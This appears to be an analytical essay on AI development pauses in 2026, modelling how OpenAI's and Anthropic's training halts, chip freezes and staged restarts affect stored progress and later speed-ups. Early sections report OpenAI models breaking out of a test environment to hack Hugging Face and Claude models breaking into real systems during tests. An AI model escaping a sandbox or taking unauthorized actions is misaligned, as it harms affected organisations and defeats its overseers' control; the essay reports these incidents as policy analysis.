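When a hold like this ends, the public gets nearly all of the held-back progress at once, in the form of a much stronger model. The safeguards come with it, though, and in this case defenders had a head start. Attackers may have had one too, since Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, reports that an unauthorized group got access to Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced it.

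Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the hold. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos but only four months after most customers could use it, so the hold seems to have used up around half of Anthropic's head start over this rival.

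### The summer's training pauses

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time. It says it immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that involved running code or using tools with internet access, then let this work resume case by case. The two-week halt to reinforcement learning covered the latest models that OpenAI meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold afterwards.

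Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Chips that would have trained Astra-class models mostly went to other models, as OpenAI's own figures later showed, so f was probably high. But OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, while capability researchers waited, which should have raised the safety rate, k.

The Preparedness Framework may not have triggered the pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) connects the two, because OpenAI had committed in the framework to stop developing a model that reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's announcement gives both the hack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, though OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The dates don't quite fit a formal trigger. OpenAI decided on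 August 7 that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. On August 18 it described the two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause had probably begun by August 4. If so, OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence, before making the finding its framework called for.

In response to the August 7 finding, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The company also voluntarily told the government it would delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

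OpenAI has published no test for ending the hold on its largest run. It said only that it wanted more evidence of alignment first. The same announcement includes a narrower, much more precise rule. If automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity. Such pauses can happen often without creating more than a negligible overhang.

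The two-week pause is over. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI later halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28, after its researchers raised safety concerns. By late November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, the company had released version 6.2 of both Astra and its sister model, Sol. It does not appear to have said publicly whether the largest planned run ever started.

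Anthropic slowed some of its training in the same weeks, after finding that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The trigger was again an incident rather than a capability threshold. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* says Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which models practice tasks) for several weeks. By early September most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

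Anthropic's arrangements for ending this slowdown were better in one respect, because they set conditions for individual teams and so allowed work to return in steps. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet certain security exit criteria.

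The two companies slowed down at about the same time, so neither can have lost much ground to the other. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, who welcomed both pauses but hoped that next time the companies would act "proactively", before losing control of anything.

### Delaying the next pretraining run

Anthropic says its latest delay is of that kind. It first mentioned the delay on October 26, in the filing for its stock-market listing. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic told investors it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the weights and other intellectual property from theft. It warned that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

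On November 30 Amodei gave more detail in a paragraph that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The run will start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November, mainly so that Anthropic can improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". No incident or suspected incident prompted the decision.

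The training run had not begun, though some news reports describe the pause as a halt to training already under way or as a delayed release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, and that it limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

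The six-week delay counts as a responsible-scaling pause, but the RSP doesn't seem to have triggered it. The version in force since July requires Anthropic to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on what competitors have, and Amodei mentions neither in his paragraph. Anthropic set a new standard, found that it fell short, and waited. That is more cautious than its written policy requires, but it leaves outsiders with no published rule for checking the decision to resume.

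Anthropic does describe how it is using the time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also replacing outside software with its own, with Claude's help, and working on its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment.

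The number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were. Amodei says the number is typical of what AI now finds across the industry. The staff moves are better evidence of the pause's likely effect, because they shift labor from capabilities to safety and so should raise k.

Smaller-scale research hasn't stopped. Anthropic assesses each significant algorithmic advance for safety and ease of monitoring before using it in training, which makes sense only if researchers are still producing such advances. Many will be ready to use in January. Anthropic is also experimenting with a rule that it must wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research.

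In early December the delay was still in effect. Amodei says Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

### The surge after a two-week or six-week pause

The table applies the earlier formulas to both companies' training pauses, using the low, central and high values of f for a halt to large runs. The release period, R, is three or eight months for OpenAI, which paused reinforcement learning, and five or 12 months for Anthropic, which has to pretrain a new model. The last three rows show what would happen if Anthropic extended its delay to three months.

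| Pause | f | Speed multiple, short R | Speed multiple, long R | Lasting delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks | 0.65 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 5 |
| | 0.73 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 4 |
| | 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.06 | 2 |
| Anthropic, six weeks | 0.65 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 16 |
| | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 12 |
| | 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.11 | 5 |
| Anthropic, if three months | 0.65 | 1.39 | 1.16 | 32 |
| | 0.73 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 25 |
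| | 0.9 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 9 |

Overhang is a weak objection to either pause as it stands. Even if a large share of the delayed progress is stored and then released quickly, Anthropic's progress would be about 25% faster than normal after a six-week pause, and OpenAI's about 15% faster after a two-week pause. Progress would exceed 1.5 times its normal rate only after a three-month delay with the least favorable inputs.

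The pauses look weaker as safety measures. With f = 0.73, a six-week pause closes 12 days of the protection deficit if safety work keeps pace with normal progress (k = 1). If the reassigned staff raise k to 1.5 during the pause, it closes about 35 days. That might be enough for a company that mainly needs to secure its weights, but it would close only a small part of a six-month deficit in alignment or testing.

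The table leaves out OpenAI's largest planned run because it is on hold for an unknown length of time, which can't go into the formula. If the hold lasted for months, it could matter more than the two-week pause.

### When rivals don't pause

The calculation so far ignores other companies. Unless they all pause too, they will keep using new chips and ideas to build stronger models. Part of the progress the paused company has to make up after it restarts is therefore its rivals' lead, and the rest of the world has already seen those capabilities.

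According to Amodei, the leading US companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. If a company leads by three months and pauses for six weeks, its lead shrinks to a month and a half. With f at 0.73, it regains about 1.1 of the 1.5 months it lost after it restarts, and ends up 2.6 months ahead. The frontier stood still for six weeks, so the surge that follows is real, though small.

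If the same company paused for five months, a rival would pass it after three. The frontier would advance again during the last two months, and the company would lose ground without delaying anyone else. A pause by a company that starts a month behind the leader wouldn't delay the frontier at all. A pause by one company can therefore hold back the most advanced capabilities for at most the length of its lead. By the same reasoning, if all the US companies paused together, they would have six to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up.

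Anthropic may not have been in front when it decided to wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account from a weak source, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and November 18. Google says the last of them ranks first on one index of coding agents. OpenAI released its 6.2 models in the same period. If either company was level with Anthropic, the delay slowed Anthropic but not the frontier.

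Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and according to Tech Trenches, they found that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to three times. At double speed, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a three-month delay would have before. But the table suggests that most of the loss is temporary, and that the lasting loss of five to 16 days is fairly small compared with a lead of a few months.

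Anthropic has usually made pausing depend on others because it fears losing a lead. In June 2026 it said it would slow down if its rivals did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse. According to an analysis from Fudan University, such an arrangement would last only if both the United States and China took part. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but won't slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. He also notes that the company's business plan relies on using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

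The six-week delay goes a little further than the June statement, because Anthropic didn't wait for anyone else. Longer delays would be harder to reconcile with its reasoning. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates that reasoning with invented odds. If a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it gets there first, and 60% when a rival does, stopping alone would be a bad bet. The argument depends on the company being right that it is safer. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and thinks its staying in the race also pushes others to go faster.

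Amodei answers that a company at the frontier can change what its rivals do. He uses "Race to the Top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and letting recruits, customers and the press put pressure on companies that lack them. On this view, a short pause by one company can be worthwhile even if it barely delays the frontier. OpenAI promised access for embedded evaluators on the day Amodei proposed it, which is some evidence for the effect. But so far no rival seems to have responded to the pretraining delay with one of its own.

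### What outsiders can and can't check

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case against the six-week delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The length is also vague, since "from November to January" could mean about five to 13 weeks, and "at least six" narrows that only slightly.

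A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raises the more damaging possibility that Anthropic has just finished pretraining one group of models and is now using its chips for post-training, as it would have done anyway. The true length of the pause would then be close to zero, so the pause would create no overhang but would also gain no extra time.

The October filing is the best evidence against this. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also disclosed the delay before the run was due to start, when it could still expect investors to treat the delay as bad news. Another commenter argues that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. These are reasons to believe a delay exists, but they don't establish how long it is.

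Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates. In September Amodei called them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and Anthropic has since given METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity organization) and the consulting firm Accenture what it calls employee-like access. But METR's stay ended on October 29, before the run was supposed to begin, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz says that companies have in practice given evaluators less than full employee access, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator could confirm a planned start date, an actual start date and a list of conditions for starting without seeing any trade secrets.

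Critics also point out that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the second essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so Tech Trenches doesn't attribute the rise to the essay.

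These releases are consistent with a real delay, because Anthropic had already pretrained the models it was selling and postponing the next run would affect customers only months later. But they also show that the delay has cost little revenue so far, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a pause threatened its current sales. The hold on new releases is a better test, and Amodei says the hold has already pushed back some launches.

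The release dates of future models will provide a rough check. By the earlier estimates, a developer needs at least 3.5 months to train and test a new model, so a run that starts in early January should not lead to a public release before late April. If Anthropic released a newly pretrained model in February, it would be hard to believe that the company had waited until January to start the run. The check works only if outsiders can tell a new base model from an improved version of an old one. Anthropic could make this easier by saying when it pretrained each model.

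## Freezing chips and research so that a pause can last for years

In 2023, Paul Christiano thought that a long, global, well-enforced pause that also stopped the production of some AI hardware would reduce the risk significantly more than RSPs would. He thought a long Western pause on large training runs, with no limit on new hardware, would have more ambiguous effects, because AI development might move to countries with laxer rules and developers would later catch up faster with the additional hardware. Christiano still advocated RSPs, which he thought could bring most of the benefit. He considered a pause on hardware unlikely without much clearer evidence of serious risk.

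Newer evidence eases the worry about other countries, at least for short pauses. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from.

Hardware is still a concern. In a five-year halt to large runs, f is about 0.46 even if chip deliveries never grow, which gives a speed multiple of 4.1 with a nine-month release period. If new chips are stopped as well, f falls to 0.24 and the multiple to 2.6.

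Keeping the speed multiple to 1.5 would require an f of at most 0.075 for a five-year pause and 0.038 for a ten-year one. Even with no new chips, algorithms could improve no faster than about a fifth of their normal pace during the five-year pause and a tenth during the ten-year one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly says, without giving numbers, that governments may have to restrict algorithmic progress as well as computation, depending on how capable AI has become.

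Most proposed agreements wouldn't cap chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Seven would register where chips are and six would track production, but only two would cap it. Tracking helps inspectors find chips, but it doesn't lower f, because the stock keeps growing.

### Replacing the chips that can train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", in which governments would halt production of chips that can train frontier models. Manufacturers could still make inference-only chips, which run approved models but can't practically train new ones. As these became available, governments would retire the old chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race.

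In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, coauthor Wesley Holliday explains that training requires certain operations that the new chips would restrict. The startup Taalas has already made an extreme version, the HC1, which has the weights of a small Meta model etched permanently into the silicon. *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that the chip generates text 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200. The HC1 also has some memory for adapters, small add-ons that adjust a model's behavior, so users could still customize a frozen model a little. Such chips aren't very attractive today because better models soon replace the one in the silicon, but a pause would remove that drawback.

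The old chips have to be replaced because most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out. Until the replacement is complete, inspectors would have to check that the remaining old chips do only inference. William Fithian, another coauthor, says the tools for this will take some time to become reliable.

Controlling chip production looks easier. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, note that a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. They conclude that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

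That condition matters because the plan doesn't stop research. In the Mint version of their article, they even suggest "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. Experiments would still become harder as the old chips disappeared. If algorithms improved at 40% of their normal pace, which is a guess, f would be about 0.16, and a ten-year pause would store 19 months of normal progress.

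If the pause then ended suddenly, developers would first need new training chips. A year of factory output at today's level would roughly replace today's stock. Training a model would take another nine months, giving an R of 21 months and a speed multiple of 1.9.

This assumes that chip factories don't expand. But they could grow to meet continued demand for inference, then later switch back to making training chips. If their output grew by 50% a year for ten years, one year of production would then supply about 63 times today's stock. That would raise f to 0.31 and the speed multiple to 2.8. Counting training chips would not reveal this overhang, so a ten-year agreement would also need to limit factory capacity or how quickly factories could switch.

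### Slowing research by making it public

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the main methods are slowing research, making AI labs more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

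Plan A includes two halts. *Executive summary* describes an early one, in which countries declare their computing infrastructure and stop all new training runs while they negotiate. Training then resumes under "total research transparency", which requires frontier companies to open-source their algorithms. The longer halt starts in 2035 and pauses AI at top-expert level for five years.

Transparency could raise or lower f. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the central promise, to "let each other see all the AI research". Companies would have less reason to seek better algorithms if rivals could copy them immediately. But everyone could use each discovery, and nobody could withdraw it after publication. In online discussion of the plan, one critic predicted that researchers would eventually publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. A commenter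 who thought this less likely estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computation.

Plan A also lets the stock of chips grow. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with coauthor Daniel Kokotajlo, the population of expert-level AIs doubles once or twice a year. If the number of chips also at least doubles each year, chip growth would be between 63% and 100% of normal. With algorithms improving at 30% of their usual pace, f would be between 0.38 and 0.53. At the middle of that range, a five-year halt would store 27 months of progress.

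With that many new chips to absorb, R might be 18 months, which gives a speed multiple of 2.5. But expert-level AIs could do much of the preparation, and if they shortened R to five months, the multiple would be 6.4. Plan A reduces the danger of a long pause more by controlling what happens at the restart than by keeping f low.

One supporter of the plan prefers a variant that heavily restricts the supply of chips, which would slow algorithmic progress as a result, and thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. The variant would also remove the largest contribution to f.

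### Keeping violators two or three years away

The Iran nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. A proposal from September 2026 applies this idea, known as breakout time, to AI. An authority would set the permitted level of capability low enough that a skilled, well-funded team breaking the rules would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, such as fully autonomous recursive self-improvement and the ability to carry out biological attacks. Such estimates are very uncertain, so the author chose two to three years in the hope that the true figure would be at least one year, giving slow institutions time to react.

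The permitted level could fall. If someone leaked a method that made algorithms 20% more efficient, the authority might order companies to delete their best model and go back to an older one. Tighter limits on chips would also help by slowing violators' progress. The author's instinct was to delete GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1 straight away.

A rough calculation shows why the level would have to change. The author thought full recursive self-improvement was one to two years away at the current pace. Suppose it is 18 months away and a violator with few chips advances at half the normal speed. At the start of the pause, breakout would take 36 months. After a five-year pause with f = 0.24, better algorithms would have provided 14 of the 18 months of progress, leaving four, so breakout would take about eight months. With f = 0.04, it would still take 31 months.

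In theory, the proposal comes close to that lower value, because it bans research into more efficient algorithms and limits how many chips anyone may hold. But a limit on each owner doesn't stop factories from supplying more owners. If chip deliveries continued at a flat rate, f would be about 0.18 over five years.

Deleting models also has a side effect, because developers would still know how they had made them. If the pause ended suddenly, they could regain the deleted progress as well as use the stored progress. The author estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are six to eight months behind the leading models. Nobody can recall those open-weight models, so deletion can set the world back by only about seven months.

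### If each pause ended suddenly

The table compares the proposals with each other and with two simpler pauses. The breakout proposal has no fixed length, so the table assumes five years and no growth in the number of chips. All the values of f are rough judgments.

| Pause | Length (months) | f | R (months) | Speed multiple | Lasting delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large runs stop, chip deliveries stay flat | 60 | 0.46 | 9 | 4.1 | 32 |
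| Large runs and new chips stop | 60 | 0.24 | 9 | 2.6 | 46 |
| Hardwired pause | 120 | 0.16 | 21 | 1.9 | 101 |
| Plan A's longer halt | 60 | 0.45 | 18 | 2.5 | 33 |
| Breakout time | 60 | 0.04 | 9 | 1.3 | 58 |

Only the breakout proposal keeps the multiple below 1.5. Rebuilding seven months of deleted progress would raise it to 2.0, though people would already have seen much of what those models could do.

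A low f also shortens the pause that safety researchers need. With k = 1 and f = 0.04, closing an 18-month protection deficit takes about 19 months, compared with 67 months if only large runs are halted. But safety researchers train models too, and a ban on algorithm research that also stopped their experiments would lower k. An agreement would therefore have to specify which experiments they could still run.

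### Leaked algorithms and hidden training runs

Fithian's case for enforcement rests on the size of a frontier training run. He says GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be very hard to disguise as other work. He adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

Better algorithms would make such a run easier to hide. The next table shows how many chips of the same type a violator would need to match the result of a 100,000-chip run in the same time, assuming that the computation needed for a given result normally halves every eight months.

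| Pace of algorithmic progress during the pause | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of normal | 59,000 | 35,000 |
| 40% of normal | 12,500 | 1,600 |
| 60% of normal | 4,400 | 200 |
| Normal | 550 | 3 |

The bottom row extrapolates a recent trend implausibly far. But even at 40% of the normal pace, a run that now fills a huge data center would need only 1,600 chips after ten years. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every enforcement policy may have a breakdown point, where training runs become too small for governments to catch. A ten-year hardwired pause could well reach that point if research continued. However, the table shows the chips needed to match an old model, and violators would need more to build a more dangerous one.

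Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that hiding violations could become easier as algorithms improve. They reply that countries would be in a repeated game, where a government might gain from cheating now but lose more later if the agreement collapsed, and monitoring would reduce its chance of getting away with cheating.

Inspectors could also monitor the research itself. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, where they could read internal messages, work logs and code. This might verify compliance with a ban on automated AI research, but it would be less effective at catching a small group that inspectors had overlooked.

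Kokotajlo says in his interview that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare, so a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the legal ones. But under Plan A the legal projects pause from 2035 to 2040. A chip freeze would prevent a hidden stock of chips from growing during those five years. If the world's stock instead tripled every year, a hidden 1% of it would end up more than twice as large as the entire stock at the start.

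Growth in computing power also makes an agreement harder to sustain. In Gan's model, a follower needs 12 months to catch a paused leader. If both countries pause while their computing power grows, a follower that cheated in secret would need only 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. As the leader has less time to notice and respond, both countries need more monitoring, until it costs more than they gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months, less than a third of the way through Plan A's longer halt.

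The exact date depends on invented values for what each country wants. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and Plan A estimates that verification would add only perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. In Gan's model, freezing the number of chips would stop the follower's catch-up time from shrinking, but in practice leaked algorithms could still shorten it.

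### The economic cost

One investor has modeled what a two-year international pause starting in 2028 would do to financial markets. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would immediately fall about 28%, and the frontier labs would lose 69% of their value. A year later the index would still be down 18%. Estimates of the immediate fall range from 19% to 36%, depending on how much the economy relies on AI and how much of AI's value requires new training runs. The investor calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary.

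The length of the pause makes little difference in this model. The index falls by 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one. If that is right, investors would resist the start of any serious pause much more than its extension. A freeze on chip production might lower the index more, since computing power keeps growing in the model.

Proponents of these proposals reply that countries could keep most of the benefits of AI without training new models. Under a hardwired pause, companies would go on selling inference, and chipmakers would have new chips to produce. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". He thinks that even if AI were frozen at today's capabilities, it would transform the world as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. In Plan A's scenario, which allows much stronger AI before its long halt, economic growth reaches about 85%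 by 2032–33. Plan A treats that figure as possible, but investors could not count on it.

These replies depend on inspectors being able to tell inference from training. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that countries that don't trust the monitoring may have to switch their chips off and let rivals confirm it. They would then lose the income from inference too. Better verification would therefore make cheating harder and also lower the cost of a long pause.

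### Whether the pause would ever end

In 2023, Matthew Barnett gave a 10–50% chance that society would legally hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Temporary measures can become permanent, as when Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Barnett expected something similar for AI because he knew of no way to prove that a new system is safe. He also thought the growing overhang would make governments reluctant to end a pause.

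Freezing chips and research weakens that last argument. A five-year pause stores about 28 months of progress if f is 0.46, but only about ten weeks if f is 0.04. However, a freeze also creates new reasons to prolong the pause. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. These companies would profit from keeping newer models off the market and might lobby to extend the pause.

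Barnett also objected to the enforcement. Small teams do much of the research on algorithms, so stopping it worldwide might require a global police state. This objection applies most to the breakout proposal, which keeps f low by banning that research. Plan A mainly regulates large computing clusters and leaves researchers free to share ideas, so its f is higher. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* argues for removing the chips instead, because governments that leave them in place will be tempted to spy on people to check for misuse. A defender of Plan A replied that a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would matter little beside Plan A's legal ones, but could give its owner a large advantage in a world that had dismantled the rest.

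The proposals also differ on when the pause should end. Holliday describes the hardwired pause as temporary, lasting perhaps ten years, and in Plan A's scenario development restarts in 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would hold back superintelligence until developers can build it safely, the kind of open-ended pause Barnett feared. A fixed date answers his objection only if governments keep to it, and they would have a strong case for an extension if the safety work was unfinished. But extending the pause would give violators more time to build superintelligence in secret.

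## Ending a pause in steps

Without rules to slow them, developers would probably take about nine months to use the progress stored during a pause of up to two years. Rules that lift the pause gradually can lengthen this release period, R. The table shows the effect for a 24-month pause with a stored share, f, of 0.8, which leaves 19.2 months of normal progress to release.

| R (months) | Speed multiple | Delay one year after the restart (months) | Lasting delay (months) |
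|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 24 | 1.8 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| 48 | 1.4 | 19.2 | 4.8 |

Capabilities end up in the same place each time, but a slow release holds them back for longer on the way.

The shortest release period that keeps the speed multiple, m, below a chosen limit is:

R = fT / (m − 1)

With a limit of 1.5, a 24-month pause needs a staged release lasting about 38 months. A six-month pause needs one of 9.6 months, which is close to what developers would take anyway, so staging matters mainly for longer pauses.

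Staging can also make a pause workable in cases where no length seemed to work. With f = 0.8, R = 6 and a three-month protection deficit, the shortest sufficient pause was 15 months and the longest tolerable pause was 3.75 months. Stretching R to 48 months raises the longest tolerable pause to 30 months, so any pause between 15 and 30 months would work. This depends on safety work keeping pace with normal progress. At a safety rate of 0.9, the longer release raises the shortest sufficient pause to 78 months.

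### How a pause can end suddenly

If the law imposing a pause simply expired, developers would know the date in advance and could have chips and trial runs ready, which would make R as short as possible. Legislators can avoid this by writing a gradual exit into the same law.

If a later legislature repeals the law or a court strikes it down, the gradual exit would probably go too. State laws could be a backstop. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants federal AI law to be a floor that states can exceed, and under that arrangement state limits could outlast a federal one. A permanent ban is more exposed to this problem, because it could also be overturned and nobody would have prepared for its end. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent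 AI.

Whoever evades the limits gets the delayed progress first, but the larger effect of evasion may be to alarm everyone else. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes a scenario in which analysts keep telling the American government that China will carry on if the United States slows down alone. A government that came to believe this during a pause might drop every limit at once.

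It could instead agree on a slower response beforehand. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". An agreement could include a faster schedule for that case, so that alarm about a rival speeds up the release without ending all control over it.

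### A ceiling on training compute

The simplest way to end a pause gradually is to limit the computation in any one training run and raise the limit on published dates. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) made an early, related suggestion that developers might collectively limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, and that an international authority might inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computation. OpenAI thought that tracking computing power and energy use could help inspectors considerably.

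A compute ceiling doesn't stop algorithms from improving. If they improve at 80% of their usual pace during a 24-month halt to large runs, they become about 5.2 times as efficient. The first run after the halt could then represent seven and a half months of normal progress even if it used no more compute than the last run before it. To resume at the capability level from before the pause, the ceiling would have to start at about a fifth of the compute used in that last run. This would also let developers try their new methods on a model about as capable as those they already know.

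Developers could get around the ceiling by doing more of whatever it leaves out, such as reinforcement learning or letting models think for longer. Amodei has considered limiting the computing power that companies devote to improving capabilities. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he would rather ban the training and deployment of models above capability thresholds set by a regulatory agency, unless the models have suitable protections.

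### Safety tests before each increase

Under such a rule, the limit rises when a developer passes a test, however long that takes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the related parts of Amodei's legislative outline, under which companies at or near the frontier would assess the risks each time they began to train a model or use it internally. Government testers or licensed outside auditors could block internal training as well as releases.

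The size of each step determines how much time testers have. In the slowest release in the table, progress runs at 1.4 times normal speed. If each step allowed six months of normal progress, developers would be ready for the next step every 4.3 months. The UK AI Security Institute took five months to build one hard hacking test, so testers would need to build several tests during the pause or make developers wait.

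Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and tests but doubts that they would constrain companies much. He can't see how to specify a risk report that companies couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic already keeps two documents, a compliance framework written for California's AI law and its own RSP. A developer could also begin preparing its next run while auditors were still examining the last model. If it always passed on time, the tests would occupy some of its staff but hardly slow it down.

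### A rule for pausing again

Earlier tests can miss things, so a gradual exit also needs a rule for stopping partway. Davidson's research note on RSPs, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), gives the most specific one. Davidson considers AI very dangerous if it triples the pace of software progress relative to 2020–23. To catch this early, he says a lab should pause if it makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause, unless the lab already has strong protections. It should also pause if AI can do many research tasks on its own. He wants labs to measure their progress every two months.

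Davidson's rule needs changes before it can work after a pause. Suppose a developer releases 19.2 months of stored progress in the six months after a 24-month halt, and measures progress by its finished models. The last 18 months would then include a year with no progress and six months with 25.2 months of progress. That total is well below the three years needed to trigger the alarm, even though progress during the surge was 4.2 times as fast as normal. Davidson also has a faster version, triggered by a year's progress in six months, which this surge would reach within three months. But that version applies only if AI is highly likely to be the cause, and here the cause would be the pause. A rule for restarts should therefore use a short window and apply whatever the cause. It also needs more frequent measurements, since two months at that speed would produce more than eight months of normal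 progress.

The lab would enforce the rule itself, though Davidson wants a responsible outside organization to approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. He also proposes a speed limit in each lab's RSP, with an exception for a lab that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. A determined company could keep its speed without violating its RSP, either by using this exception or by adopting a new RSP with a higher limit.

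OpenAI seems to have paused twice in 2026 without such a rule. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that in September the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time while it worked on safety and security. It had begun restarting from its earlier two-week halt only weeks before. Altman and Brockman mention a "real competitive cost" but no published threshold.

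### Waiting before a new model does research

Amodei's speed limit applies to a different step, when a new model starts helping to build its successor. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a voluntary version and a legal one. The voluntary version is a 14-day wait, which Anthropic is already trying out. Under the legal version, every frontier developer would at first wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model for capabilities research, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

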